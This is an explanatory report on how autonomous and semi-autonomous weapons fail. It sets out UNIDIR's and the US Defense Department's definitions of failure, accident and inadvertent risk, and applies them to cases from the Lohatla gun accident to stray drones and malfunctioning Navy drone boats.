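# Accidents, failures and inadvertent risk in autonomous weapons

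## Failure, accident and inadvertent risk: what the three terms mean

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages (uses force against) targets without further action by an operator. Navies have long had guns of this kind, which shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim. Newer systems search an area of land or sea for vehicles, radars or people. Like any complicated machine, these weapons go wrong, and discussions of how this happens use three terms that are easy to confuse: failure, accident and inadvertent risk.

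The definition of an autonomous weapon here follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a policy directive that *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced. Under the 2012 directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can attack without waiting for a person, even if someone is watching it and can stop it. Government experts meeting in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons used much the same wording in their draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). They added that a weapon still qualifies if an operator set its target parameters beforehand, or if people use it only to destroy objects.

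Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations. In 2016 France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems under no human supervision. In 2018 China listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills regardless of conditions and targets. Under the French definition there were no accidents to study, because no such weapons existed. The word "accident" hardly applies under the Chinese definition, since a weapon that kills regardless of target has no limits to exceed. The American definition is broader and covers several decades of incidents. The debate continues, and in November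 2026 states gave the Geneva experts two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A weapon needs its own definition of accident because its purpose is to cause harm. If a lift or a lawnmower injures someone, something has gone wrong, but a weapon that injures the person its user aimed at has worked. Whether an injury was an accident therefore depends on what somebody intended. This is fairly easy to establish with a rifle, because the soldier meant to hit one person at one moment. The users of an autonomous weapon decide earlier and less specifically. They choose a kind of target, an area and a period, and the machine determines the rest. As Anews pointed out in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know precisely which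 target the weapon will strike, or when and where. An accident with such a weapon has to be some kind of departure from the limits its users intended.

### UNIDIR's definitions

The fullest attempt to classify these risks is *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Most of the diplomatic debate at the time concerned a "responsibility gap", the question of who answers for an attack when a machine chose the target. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the invitation to a public event in Geneva on 11 April of that year, UNIDIR complained that discussions of risk had dealt almost entirely with weapons that work as their designers and operators intend. It convened a meeting of experts the same month. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*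 thanks fourteen participants, including Paul Scharre, who had written on the operational risks of autonomous weapons, Wendell Wallach, the author of a book on keeping technology under control, and UNIDIR's John Borrie. The paper's chart of possible causes of failure came from their discussion, though UNIDIR took sole responsibility for the views in the paper.

UNIDIR took its definition of "failure" from the Department of Defense's 2012 directive. Under that definition, a system fails when it suffers an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or cannot "perform as intended or designed". The directive gives an open-ended list of causes. Some arise on the weapon's own side: human error, problems in how people and machines interact, malfunctions, poor communications and software coding errors. The enemy can cause other failures through cyber attacks, tampering with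 the supply chain, jamming (drowning out signals), spoofing (sending false ones) or decoys. The list also includes unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

Under this definition, a "perceived" loss of function is enough, so an operator who wrongly believes that the weapon has stopped obeying is already dealing with a failure. The phrase "intended or designed" also names two standards, and a system can meet one without meeting the other. UNIDIR repeats a possibly apocryphal story about engineers who trained a computer to recognise tanks in photographs and found that it had learnt to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Such a program does what its training made it do, but not what its makers wanted. Because no designer wrote the rule it follows, "as designed" has little meaning for a system of this sort, which leaves "as intended" as the standard for judging failure.

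UNIDIR defines an accident as a failure with "unintended and harmful outcomes for humans". For weapons whose users intend to hurt people, the institute counts harm as unintended if it falls on someone nobody meant to harm or occurs "at a time or place not intended".

An invented case shows how the limits work. A commander sends an armed drone to search one valley for two hours and attack tanks. If the drone kills a farmer on a tractor, it has hit the wrong person. If its clock fails and it kills an enemy tank crew an hour after a ceasefire, it has hit the intended kind of target at the wrong time. If it drifts over a border and kills a tank crew in the next valley, it has attacked in the wrong place. A breach of any one limit is enough. Without the limits on time and place, the second and third attacks would look like successes.

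It is less clear how much these definitions depend on the word "failure". UNIDIR's restatement covers events in which the weapon causes harm and omits the word, which leaves room for deaths that occur while the machine works as built, as when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Whether there has been a failure also depends on what counts as "the system". When a crew misreads a correct display, the system has failed if it includes the crew, but not if it is the machine alone. The department's list of causes includes human error, which favours the wider reading, but neither the department nor UNIDIR says outright that the crew is part of the system.

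UNIDIR treats "accident" as narrower than "failure", since a failure need not hurt anybody, and also as narrower than "inadvertent risk". Inadvertent risk can also include assumptions, processes and socio-technical systems that make failures or accidents more likely, or worse, without directly causing them. A socio-technical system is a machine together with the people, training, procedures and organisations that make it work. Even before anyone is hurt, inadvertent risk could include planners' assumption that no civilians use a road after dark, or a supply office's decision to send out new software before the testers have finished with it.

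UNIDIR notes, for example, that aircraft have had accidents while the autopilot was working correctly, because the controls were confusing, the crew was distracted, or the pilots misunderstood what the autopilot was doing. Repairing every part of the aircraft would not remove these causes.

### An invented count

Suppose an army uses an autonomous weapon 1,000 times. The weapon fails in 50 of those uses, and in 5 of the 50 the failure injures someone outside the intended limits. The failure rate is 5 per cent, the accident rate is 0.5 per cent, and one failure in ten becomes an accident.

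In the other 45 failures, the weapon may have fallen into a field, returned without firing, or hit an empty shed. A few of the 45 might even have hurt someone. If the weapon struck the second tank in a column instead of the first, for example, it failed, but the people it hurt were within the limits. The only difference between the 5 and the 45 may be who happened to be nearby. An army that investigates only the 5 ignores nine-tenths of its failures and most of what it could learn about the weapon's reliability.

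An inadvertent risk is a condition associated with a higher failure rate, so it can't be added to the example as a third count of events. Suppose that crews who had missed a refresher course made 300 of the 1,000 invented uses and had 30 of the 50 failures. Their failure rate is 10 per cent, while the trained crews, with 20 failures in 700 uses, have a rate of just under 3 per cent. The missed course goes with a failure rate three and a half times as high, but it was also present in the 270 uses where those crews had no failure. It may not be the cause, since those crews may also have done most of the night work. To find such a condition, an investigator needs records of the uses without failures, which a file on the five accidents will not contain.

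### Where the definitions strain

In *Unintentional risks*, his slides for the April event, Borrie (2016) defined risk as "the possibility of some bad event happening" and wrote it as the probability of the event times its consequences. An accident is an event that has already happened, so it is not a narrower kind of risk.

Borrie's own formula can repair the definition. The accident is the bad event, and the assumptions, processes and arrangements are whatever increases one of the formula's two factors, which are the likelihood and consequences in UNIDIR's phrase. Poor training raises the probability, while a bigger warhead may raise only the consequences. In the invented count, the chance of an accident is 5 in 1,000, so if each accident injures two people, the expected harm is one injury per hundred uses, and any condition can be assessed by how much it changes that figure. "Inadvertent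 risk" then works as the name of a subject that covers the accidents that could happen and what makes them more likely or worse. UNIDIR also uses "unintentional risk", in the paper's title and elsewhere, without distinguishing the two terms, so it is probably safe to treat them as the same.

UNIDIR's definition of an accident requires harm to humans, so it excludes damage to property. If the drone in the valley mistakes an empty ambulance for a troop carrier and burns it, that is a failure but not an accident. Property is left out because the paper is about hazards to human life, which a count of lost vehicles doesn't measure. But the definition fits poorly with weapons whose users mostly aim them at objects, and with damage that hurts people later on. UNIDIR does not say how direct the harm must be, so it is unclear whether an accident has occurred if the drone wrecks a pumping station and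 people fall ill from bad water the following week.

Foreseen collateral damage is the hardest case to classify. Collateral damage is harm to civilians or civilian objects that is incidental to an attack on a military target. Suppose a commander sends the drone against a tank beside a farmhouse, judging the attack lawful and knowing that the family inside may die, though nobody intends to harm them. The family dies. These deaths are not accidents if an accident must be a failure, because nothing failed, but they arguably are if an accident is any harm to people whom nobody meant to harm. The Department of Defense's term "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage only when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

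There is a good reason not to count such deaths as accidents, because the word would hide somebody's decision. But calling them intended would put the family in the same category as the tank crew, so it is better to report such deaths in a separate category.

### Mishap and hazard

Engineers who build weapons for the Pentagon use different terms, taken from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. A mishap is an event that unintentionally kills, injures or sickens someone, damages or destroys equipment or property, or harms the environment. A hazard is a "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, and a causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. For example, a fault in a timer (causal factor) could leave a drone armed past its two-hour limit (hazard), and the drone could then kill a shepherd (mishap).

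"Mishap" is broader than UNIDIR's "accident" in two ways. It includes property damage, such as a burnt ambulance or a sunken drone, and the event doesn't have to begin with a failure, because the department defines a mishap by its outcome. The table applies the three terms to four hypothetical cases.

| Invented case | Failure? | Accident in UNIDIR's sense? | Mishap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone loses its bearings and crashes at sea | Yes | No | Yes |
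| It takes a tractor for a tank and wounds the driver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It takes an empty bus for a troop carrier and destroys it | Yes | No | Yes |
| It destroys the right tank, and the blast kills a bystander whose death the commander foresaw | No | Only if an accident needs no failure | Only if a foreseen death is "unintentional" |

Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing by a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, explained that the standard's drafters put "unplanned" into the definition of a hazard to stress that people do not normally plan mishaps. They made an exception for environmental damage, which counts as a mishap even when it results from a planned event, so that environmental specialists can use the same method. A test firing that goes as planned but poisons a stream is therefore a mishap. The drafters made no similar exception for people killed in a planned attack.

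Eleven years later, in September 2023, the department amended the standard to add a definition of "civilian harm", according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), which was presented to a defence industry conference. The definition covers civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to civilian objects, that result from military operations, and it does not depend on intention. The family in the farmhouse has therefore suffered civilian harm whatever the commander intended. Hales mentions no change to "mishap" or "hazard", so those terms apparently still depend on what was unintentional or unplanned.

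The standard's closest term to inadvertent risk is "hazard", since both concern what could happen. But a hazard is one step from the harm, like the drone that stays armed, while UNIDIR also wants to include things several steps back, such as a habit of not questioning the machine. Engineers have the advantage of being able to grade hazards. The Department of Defense defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability, and plots the two on a grid. A hazard that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, and it rates at least a medium risk even when the mishap is improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million. A hazard comes off the grid only when it is eliminated, and the department requires designers to do that by changing the system itself, not through doctrine, training or warnings.

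### Escalation, complexity and tight coupling

"Inadvertent" has another use in strategic studies that is easily confused with this one. Inadvertent escalation happens when a government's deliberate action widens or intensifies a conflict in a way it did not intend. For example, an air force bombs a radar station to protect its own aircraft, and the other side, which also relies on that station for warning of a nuclear attack, concludes that one is coming. The pilots hit their target and every weapon worked, but their government did not intend the enemy's reaction. In an accident with an autonomous weapon, by contrast, nobody intended the harm itself.

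An accident can still set off an escalation. UNIDIR lists "unintended escalation in a crisis" among the possible results of a failure, along with civilian deaths and the killing of friendly troops. Its chart of causes also includes "flash war", a term modelled on flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and drive prices down before any trader can step in. Autonomous weapons on two sides might react to one another in the same way. Experts had raised this concern by 2016, but the paper gives no case of it happening.

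The flash crash combined two properties that the sociologist Charles Perrow made famous in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and UNIDIR bases much of its argument on them. One is complexity. A complex system has many connected parts, and some of the connections are hidden, so when something fails it is not obvious which part caused it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave. The other is tight coupling, which means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" and a change in one immediately affects the other. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, a trivial fault can lead to what Perrow called a system accident, spreading by a route nobody foresaw and faster than anyone can respond.

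UNIDIR thought that autonomous weapons would probably have both properties. A program that has learnt its rules from data is hard for even its operators to inspect, and a commander who wants radio silence gives up the chance to intervene. Backups do not necessarily help, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest. UNIDIR concluded that accidents are inevitable in such systems.

Scholars of "high reliability" organisations dispute the claim that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. They point to aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers, who handle very dangerous technology with fewer accidents than one would expect, and they credit good design, constant training and a preoccupation with what might go wrong. The two camps may differ more in tone than in substance, because an inevitable accident might happen once in a thousand uses or once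 in ten million, and that rate is most of what matters when deciding whether to field a weapon. UNIDIR also had to argue from reactors, space shuttles and an oil rig, because few if any weapons then in service were autonomous in a general way. Complexity and tight coupling are best treated as conditions to look for in a particular incident. Where they are present, they belong under inadvertent risk, but they prove nothing about the incident by themselves.

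### Four questions for every incident

The definitions reduce to four questions, which can be put to any incident.

1. *Did the system fail to perform as intended?* Where machine and crew come apart, this needs two answers, one for the machine alone and one for the machine together with the people and procedures around it.

2. *Did a person come to harm?* If only objects suffered, there was no accident in UNIDIR's sense, though an engineer would still record a mishap.

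3. *Was the harm outside the intended limits?* To answer, one has to know what the limits were: which persons or objects, over what period, in what area. Orders and settings of that kind are often secret.

4. *Which conditions made the harm likelier without directly causing it?* UNIDIR gives no test of directness. Its chart even places poor training and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it) among the causes of failure, although its definition of inadvertent risk would seem to cover them. A workable test is to ask what was also true on the days when nothing happened. The direct cause is whatever was different this time.

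An event is an accident under UNIDIR's stricter wording if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. If only the first of those answers is yes, the event is a harmless failure. If the first is no and the other two are yes, people have been killed or injured outside the limits while the system did what its makers and users intended, and the event is an accident under one of UNIDIR's two sentences but not the other. The fourth question is worth asking whatever the other answers are, and also after a near miss, when it is usually easier to act on the answer.

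## Harm in the wrong place or at the wrong time: an anti-aircraft gun, a homing missile and landmines

A weapon can break the limits on place or time in UNIDIR's definition of an accident and still hit the kind of target its users intended. More often several limits fail together, since a gun that swings the wrong way will probably hit the wrong people as well. The limits are still worth separating because machines can keep to some of them much better than others. A steel stop can hold a gun within an arc and a clock can switch off a mine, but neither can tell a soldier from a farmer. Armed forces therefore often use place and time as substitutes for identity. They close an area for some hours and assume that whatever the weapon finds there is a target. This works only if the device does not fail and nothing other than targets is in the area.

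Most of the weapons below were not fully autonomous. The gun crews at Lohatla aimed by hand, and a pilot picked the target for the Harpoon missile. But a firing range or a closed stretch of sea has known boundaries, so it is easier to tell what the users intended than with newer weapons.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen at Lohatla, a South African army training centre in the Northern Cape. The gun was a twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikon Mark V. As minister of defence, Lekota (2007) gave parliament the official sequence of events in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*.

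The soldiers of 101 Battery were firing live ammunition for the first time in the exercise. Their eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart and facing the same way, and were to fire at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aim the gun and then clamp the barrel in position. In the other mode, electric, the barrel moves freely within safety boundaries that a computer applies.

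After firing began, the gun at the right-hand end of the row stopped. Technicians repaired it while the other guns went on firing, which Lekota described as normal drill. When its crew started again, the gun swung completely to the left, pointing along the row, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second. The burst hit the next gun first, then killed or injured soldiers at the guns further along.

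The number of deaths is undisputed, but accounts of the burst differ widely. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, wrote the next day that the gun had sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied two magazines of 250 rounds, whereas Lekota put the capacity of a magazine at 137. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), a report of the minister's appearance in parliament, gives the length of the burst as an eighth of a second. At least one of the figures must be wrong, because firing fifteen shells in that time would mean 120 a second from a single barrel, which is not credible for a cannon of this size.

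Much of the early coverage raised the possibility of a computer fault. Hosken and colleagues called the gun "computerised", and The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch was to blame. MountainRunner's blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* called the gun a robot in its headline, but quoted an official who assumed that the problem was mechanical. The post also included a suggestion that the defence force had rushed its purchases in the 1990s and might have taken shortcuts in testing the gun's upgrades.

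The army's board of inquiry, led by the retired general Johan Jooste, blamed a mechanical part. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported the board's finding that a connection had broken on gun 124 between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, and a selector lever, which apparently switches it between hand and motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about this or explained how to correct or maintain the part. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that a police investigation also ruled out software and human negligence.

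The evidence for this finding is decent but second-hand. The public learned of it from Lekota, whose own department had trained the crews and maintained the guns, and neither Semono nor Engelbrecht explains how the broken connection made the gun swing. An opposition party was complaining in the week before he announced the finding that he had not released the completed report, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Lindiwe Sisulu, a later defence minister, told parliament that the matter was so sensitive that the chief of the Defence Force would brief her on the findings in person, if she asked, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*. Still, anyone with access to the guns could check a claim about ten sheared pins, and a mechanical break fits a gun in manual mode better than a software fault does. The computer's boundaries may have been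 the missing safeguard, since they applied only in the mode that the crews were not using, but it is unclear whether they would have held after the connection broke.

Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, rejected the finding that nobody had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to have lacked its end-stops, which keep the mounting within a set arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power if it reaches the edge. Young thought fitting them should be a standard precaution. If he was right, the broken part made the gun start turning, and without the stops it could turn far enough to face the next crew.

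On the four questions, Lohatla is an accident under either of UNIDIR's wordings, because the machine failed, people died, and the harm was outside the limits. Since this was an exercise, any injury would have been outside them, so the limit on place is not needed to classify the event. That limit matters more for prevention, because an end-stop can keep the gun pointing down the range without any information about who is standing nearby.

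The conditions behind the accident had been present on days when nobody was hurt. If the pins on the ten guns had already sheared, a random draw of eight of the army's 48 guns would have included at least one with a sheared pin about 87% of the time. Two days earlier, another battery's eight guns had each fired between 500 and 800 rounds in the same exercise without trouble. Judged by what was different this time, the direct cause was the break on gun 124. The worn pins elsewhere, the missing maintenance advice and the unreported failure abroad belong under inadvertent risk. So does the layout of the guns, which the instructors had chosen for teaching. It put seven other crews in the line of fire, though it did not make the gun swing.

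### The missile and the freighter

Unlike the weapon at Lohatla, the missile that hit the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* may have stayed inside the area its users had set for it. On 12 December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 from the carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile, carrying no explosive, at an old hulk in the Pacific Missile Range off Hawaii. The missile instead struck the freighter about 80 miles north-west of Kauai and killed a 36-year-old crewman, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). The Indian embassy also reported several injuries, which nobody had confirmed.

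The reference page *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon* describes how the missile finds its target in stages. Before launch, the crew enters the target's expected position. The missile flies towards that point at low altitude, using instruments that track its orientation and need no view of the target. At a set distance from the point, a radar in the nose switches on, searches the sea ahead and locks on to a target. If the radar finds nothing, the missile destroys itself. A crew that knows only the target's direction can use bearing-only launch, in which the radar is on from the start and scans 45 degrees to either side of the flight path.

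The pilot chooses a ship, but the missile receives only an area to search, so it may find a different ship if one is there. How likely this is depends on how much sea the radar scans. In bearing-only mode, the radar scans a quarter of a circle, which covers about 79 square miles out to a distance of 10 miles and about 314 out to 20. Doubling the distance quadruples the area and roughly quadruples the chance of including another ship.

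The crew can reduce this risk by switching the radar on later, when the missile is closer to the target's expected position. But the crew then has to know that position more precisely, or the missile may miss the target. The designers offered the later setting mainly to protect against enemy countermeasures, but the same trade-off applies to avoiding a passing freighter. The 1988 press accounts do not give the mode or setting the pilot used.

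In a statement quoted in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988), the Navy said the pilot had fired close enough to the freighter's path that the seeker guided on the freighter instead of the target hulk. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the launch took place beyond visual range of both ships, so the pilot could not have seen that the missile might home on the wrong one.

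The Navy and the freighter's captain disagreed about why the *Jagvivek* was there. The Navy said the ship was in restricted waters. The Navy had given notice of the exercise four days earlier and broadcast warnings by radio, and its standard practice was to survey the area for ships and aircraft before firing. The captain, P. M. Mirchandani, said he had followed a course the range gave him and that, 40 minutes before the missile struck, the range had told him he was clear of the danger area. The Navy promised to investigate his claim.

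Both accounts could be partly true, because permission to proceed can go out of date. Assuming the freighter was doing 15 knots, it would have covered more than 11 miles in 40 minutes. At the speed and nominal range the spokesman gave, 684 miles an hour and 65 miles, the missile's flight would have lasted under six minutes, and the ship would have moved little more than a mile and a half in that time. So the risk probably arose before launch, from what the Navy knew or assumed about the ships in the area.

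It is hard to say what failed. The seeker found a ship and homed in on it, as designed. But the exercise did not go as the Navy intended, so there was a failure if the system includes the range controllers and their survey of the sea. The limit on place is also hard to apply. By the Navy's account, the missile hit the freighter inside an area that the Navy had closed for missile firing, while the closure was in force. If "place" means the range rather than the hulk's position, the missile stayed within the limits on place and time, and the only error was that it hit the wrong ship. A closed area protects outsiders only while they stay out of it. The assumption that they had done so is a clear example of inadvertent risk, since it would have been harmless on any day when no ship came by.

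### Mines after the war

The limit on time matters most for landmines. A victim-activated mine explodes when a person or vehicle presses on it or disturbs a tripwire. Because nobody has to give an order, it resembles a very simple autonomous weapon, although its trigger hardly "selects" anything and American policy on autonomous weapons excludes mines. Armies lay mines to stop an enemy's advance, as Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* (2026) notes, and many remain live for decades after the fighting ends.

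Suppose a mine kills a farmer thirty years after a peace treaty, working exactly as designed. If an accident has to be a failure, and a machine fails only when it departs from its design, the farmer's death was not an accident. This seems the wrong result for a definition that explicitly covers harm at an unintended time.

One solution is to judge failure by intention instead of design. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a failure as a situation in which the system no longer behaves as its human operator intends. By this definition, the mine failed when the war ended, even though the mine itself had not changed. UNIDIR's chart of possible causes supports this reading because it includes a change in "context for lethal force" after launch, and a ceasefire is such a change.

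The drawback is that "failure" no longer describes the equipment. Every mine in a field would fail when two governments signed an agreement, even though nothing was wrong with the mines. Scharre's approach does help in judging danger, however, because he measures a system's potential for damage partly by the time between the start of a failure and the moment when someone can correct it. He presumes that even a fully autonomous system eventually completes its task and stops, and that its operator then finds out what it did. A mine has no such stopping point, so its failure, in his sense, can last as long as its explosive works.

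Even a test based on intention works only if someone intended the danger from the mines to end at some point. If a commander laid mines to hold a road until the spring, a death in the summer falls outside that limit. Many of those who lay mines probably never think about the date. They set no time limit that a later death could exceed, so calling a farmer's death an accident wrongly implies that they meant to limit the danger. In these cases, the missing limit is itself the inadvertent risk. Others know that the mines will outlast the war. The resulting deaths are closer to foreseen collateral damage and belong with it in a separate category.

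International law deals with part of the problem by requiring some landmines to stop working after a set time. In 1996, states adopted Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its Technical Annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and for those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked areas. The first is that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to blow themselves up within 30 days. The second adds a back-up called self-deactivation, in which an essential component, such as a battery, permanently runs out. With both mechanisms together, no more than one in a thousand activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

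| Time since laying | Limit in the Technical Annex | Most that may remain of 10,000 activated mines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct | 1,000 |
| 120 days | 1 in 1,000 may still function as a mine | 10 |

If 1,000 of the 10,000 mines fail to destroy themselves, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them to meet the second limit, a success rate of 99 per cent. If only 200 fail, the back-up can miss 10 of them, or 5 per cent, and still meet the limit. In the first case, about 990 disabled mines stay in the ground with their explosive inside. They look the same as the 10 live ones, so a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as dangerous.

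If someone steps on one of the 10 mines still active on day 121 and dies, the mine has failed, because both mechanisms should have worked by then, and the death is an accident even under UNIDIR's stricter wording. The batch as a whole has still met its specification. An army that scatters 10,000 of these mines can expect a few to stay active past their term and can calculate beforehand how many, so the design includes some accidents even though their dates are unintended.

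Even a low failure rate can leave many live mines when an army uses millions of them. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines. It does not indicate whether they will have timers, and the annex does not require timers on mines that soldiers lay by hand within marked areas. But if an army scattered 15 million mines that only just met the limits, 1.5 million would be unexploded after a month and 15,000 would still be live after four months. Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines with or without timers.

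Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). This latest count comes from *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It is about 10 per cent higher than the previous year's figure of 6,279, reported in Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties. Children were half of the civilian casualties whose ages were recorded, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). The true total is probably higher, because many cases go unreported.

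Not all of the 6,929 casualties were harmed at an unintended time. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891, in a civil war in which both sides are still laying mines. Whoever laid a new mine there last year presumably wanted it to be live last year. Those who died may have been the wrong people, but most of them died when the mines were meant to be live. Syria is a better example of harm at an unintended time. Casualties there rose by more than half, to 1,602, as civilians went home after the fall of the Assad government at the end of 2024, and a *Monitor* co-author called it "a post-war crisis".

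The total also includes both devices that worked as designed and devices that failed. An old mine that explodes under a returning family has functioned as built, whereas a shell that explodes in a child's hands was meant to go off on impact and didn't. The difference hardly matters to the child's family or a clearance team, but the shell is the clearer case of an accident under UNIDIR's stricter wording, even though the failure and the death may be years apart.

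### A drone in an Estonian field

Early on 24 August 2025 a drone came down and exploded in a field in Tartu County, southern Estonia. A farmer found the wreckage and a crater the next day. The explosion caused no injuries or major property damage, according to TWZ's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025), although officials warned that a hit on a home could have been far worse.

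Two days after the crash, Margo Palloson, the head of Estonia's Internal Security Service, gave a preliminary explanation, carried by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2025). He said he had reason to believe that this was a Ukrainian drone on its way to Russian targets, and that Russia had pushed it off course by jamming GPS and by other electronic means. According to TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia* (2025), the head of the Estonian forces' intelligence centre said that Russia jams signals to protect its own strategic sites and was not aiming at Estonia.

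The investigation ended in December 2025 with a more cautious finding, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*, which draws on Estonian press reports. Investigators examined the debris, found residue of the kind of explosive that attack drones carry, and used residents' recordings of the flight and the blast. They concluded that the evidence pointed to a drone of Ukrainian origin, which had probably entered Latvia from Russian airspace before it reached Estonia, and they found no sign that Estonia was the target. They could not establish the exact route or whose actions had brought the drone there. They would have needed legal assistance from Russia to go further, and legal cooperation with Russia was not working. Jamming therefore remains the likely explanation but is not an official finding.

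A drone can stray off course when it loses its satellite signal, because it must rely on other means of navigation and small errors grow with distance. If its heading is off by 5 degrees, it will be about 26 kilometres to one side after flying 300 kilometres. Spoofing is harder to detect, because the drone receives a false position and corrects its course to match. The Estonian engineer Ivo Müürsepp explained that a spoofed drone flies an unintended course while its own readings appear normal.

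If jamming was the cause, the case is a failure by the US Defense Department's definition. The drone seriously breached the limit on where it could strike by exploding in a country that was not at war, but it was not an accident in UNIDIR's sense because it hurt nobody.

It is also harder to limit where such a drone is armed than to limit how long a mine is armed. A designer could have the drone's warhead disarm itself outside a permitted area, as a mine deactivates when its battery runs down after a permitted period. But the drone would need to determine its position, which jamming prevents, and spoofing might give it a false position inside the permitted area. Enemy transmissions do not stop an onboard clock, so the drone could instead disarm itself after the longest flight its mission needs. This would limit how far it could stray while armed, but not in which direction.

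Whoever launched the drone presumably meant it to hit something in Russia, and whoever jammed it, if anyone did, meant it to miss. If the jamming was only defensive, neither side wanted an explosion in Estonia. If Russia steered the drone there on purpose, calling the explosion an accident would conceal a Russian attack, even though the drone's users never intended it to land there. The Estonian investigators found no evidence of that in 2025. ComplexDiscovery reports that at least ten drones have entered the airspace of Finland and the Baltic states since March 2026, and that it is still unresolved whether Russia diverts any of them deliberately. Western officials have so far treated the incursions as accidents. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former Latvian defence official, has warned that it can take several days to establish who was responsible, and that if a diverted drone hit a school, a government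 would be under pressure to respond before it knew.

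## Failures that are not accidents: drone-boat tests in 2025 and the Patriot battery at Dhahran in 1991

Many failures hurt nobody, including the drone crash in Estonia and several failures in the US Navy's 2025 tests of drone boats. A failure is harder to classify when a defensive weapon doesn't fire and an enemy's weapon kills the people the defensive weapon was there to protect. This happened with a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia in 1991.

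### Three tests of drone boats

In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to acquire thousands of aerial and sea drones quickly. One of its boats is the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, an uncrewed 16-foot speedboat made by BlackSea Technologies. Software from other companies can steer it. Between May and July 2025 at least three Navy tests of drone boats went wrong.

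In May more than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software did not follow instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration at once. The Wall Street Journal saw the sailors' report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes the Journal's article.

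The second failure came on 23 June at Channel Islands Harbor Marina in California, where support boats were towing GARCs out to sea. Katrina Manson describes it in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The engines were in neutral, and the autonomy software was off as a precaution until the boats were well away from the harbour. One GARC, running software from the defence contractor L3Harris, lurched forward. Its autonomy mode had come on, and it had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Then it turned and sped back towards the capsized boat. Another captain put his vessel in the way, and a third boat pulled the man out. The episode lasted three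 minutes.

UNIDIR warned in 2016 that people working with autonomous machines often struggle to understand what the machines are doing in time to step in. The towboat's captain had no means of taking control of the drone, even if he understood what it was doing.

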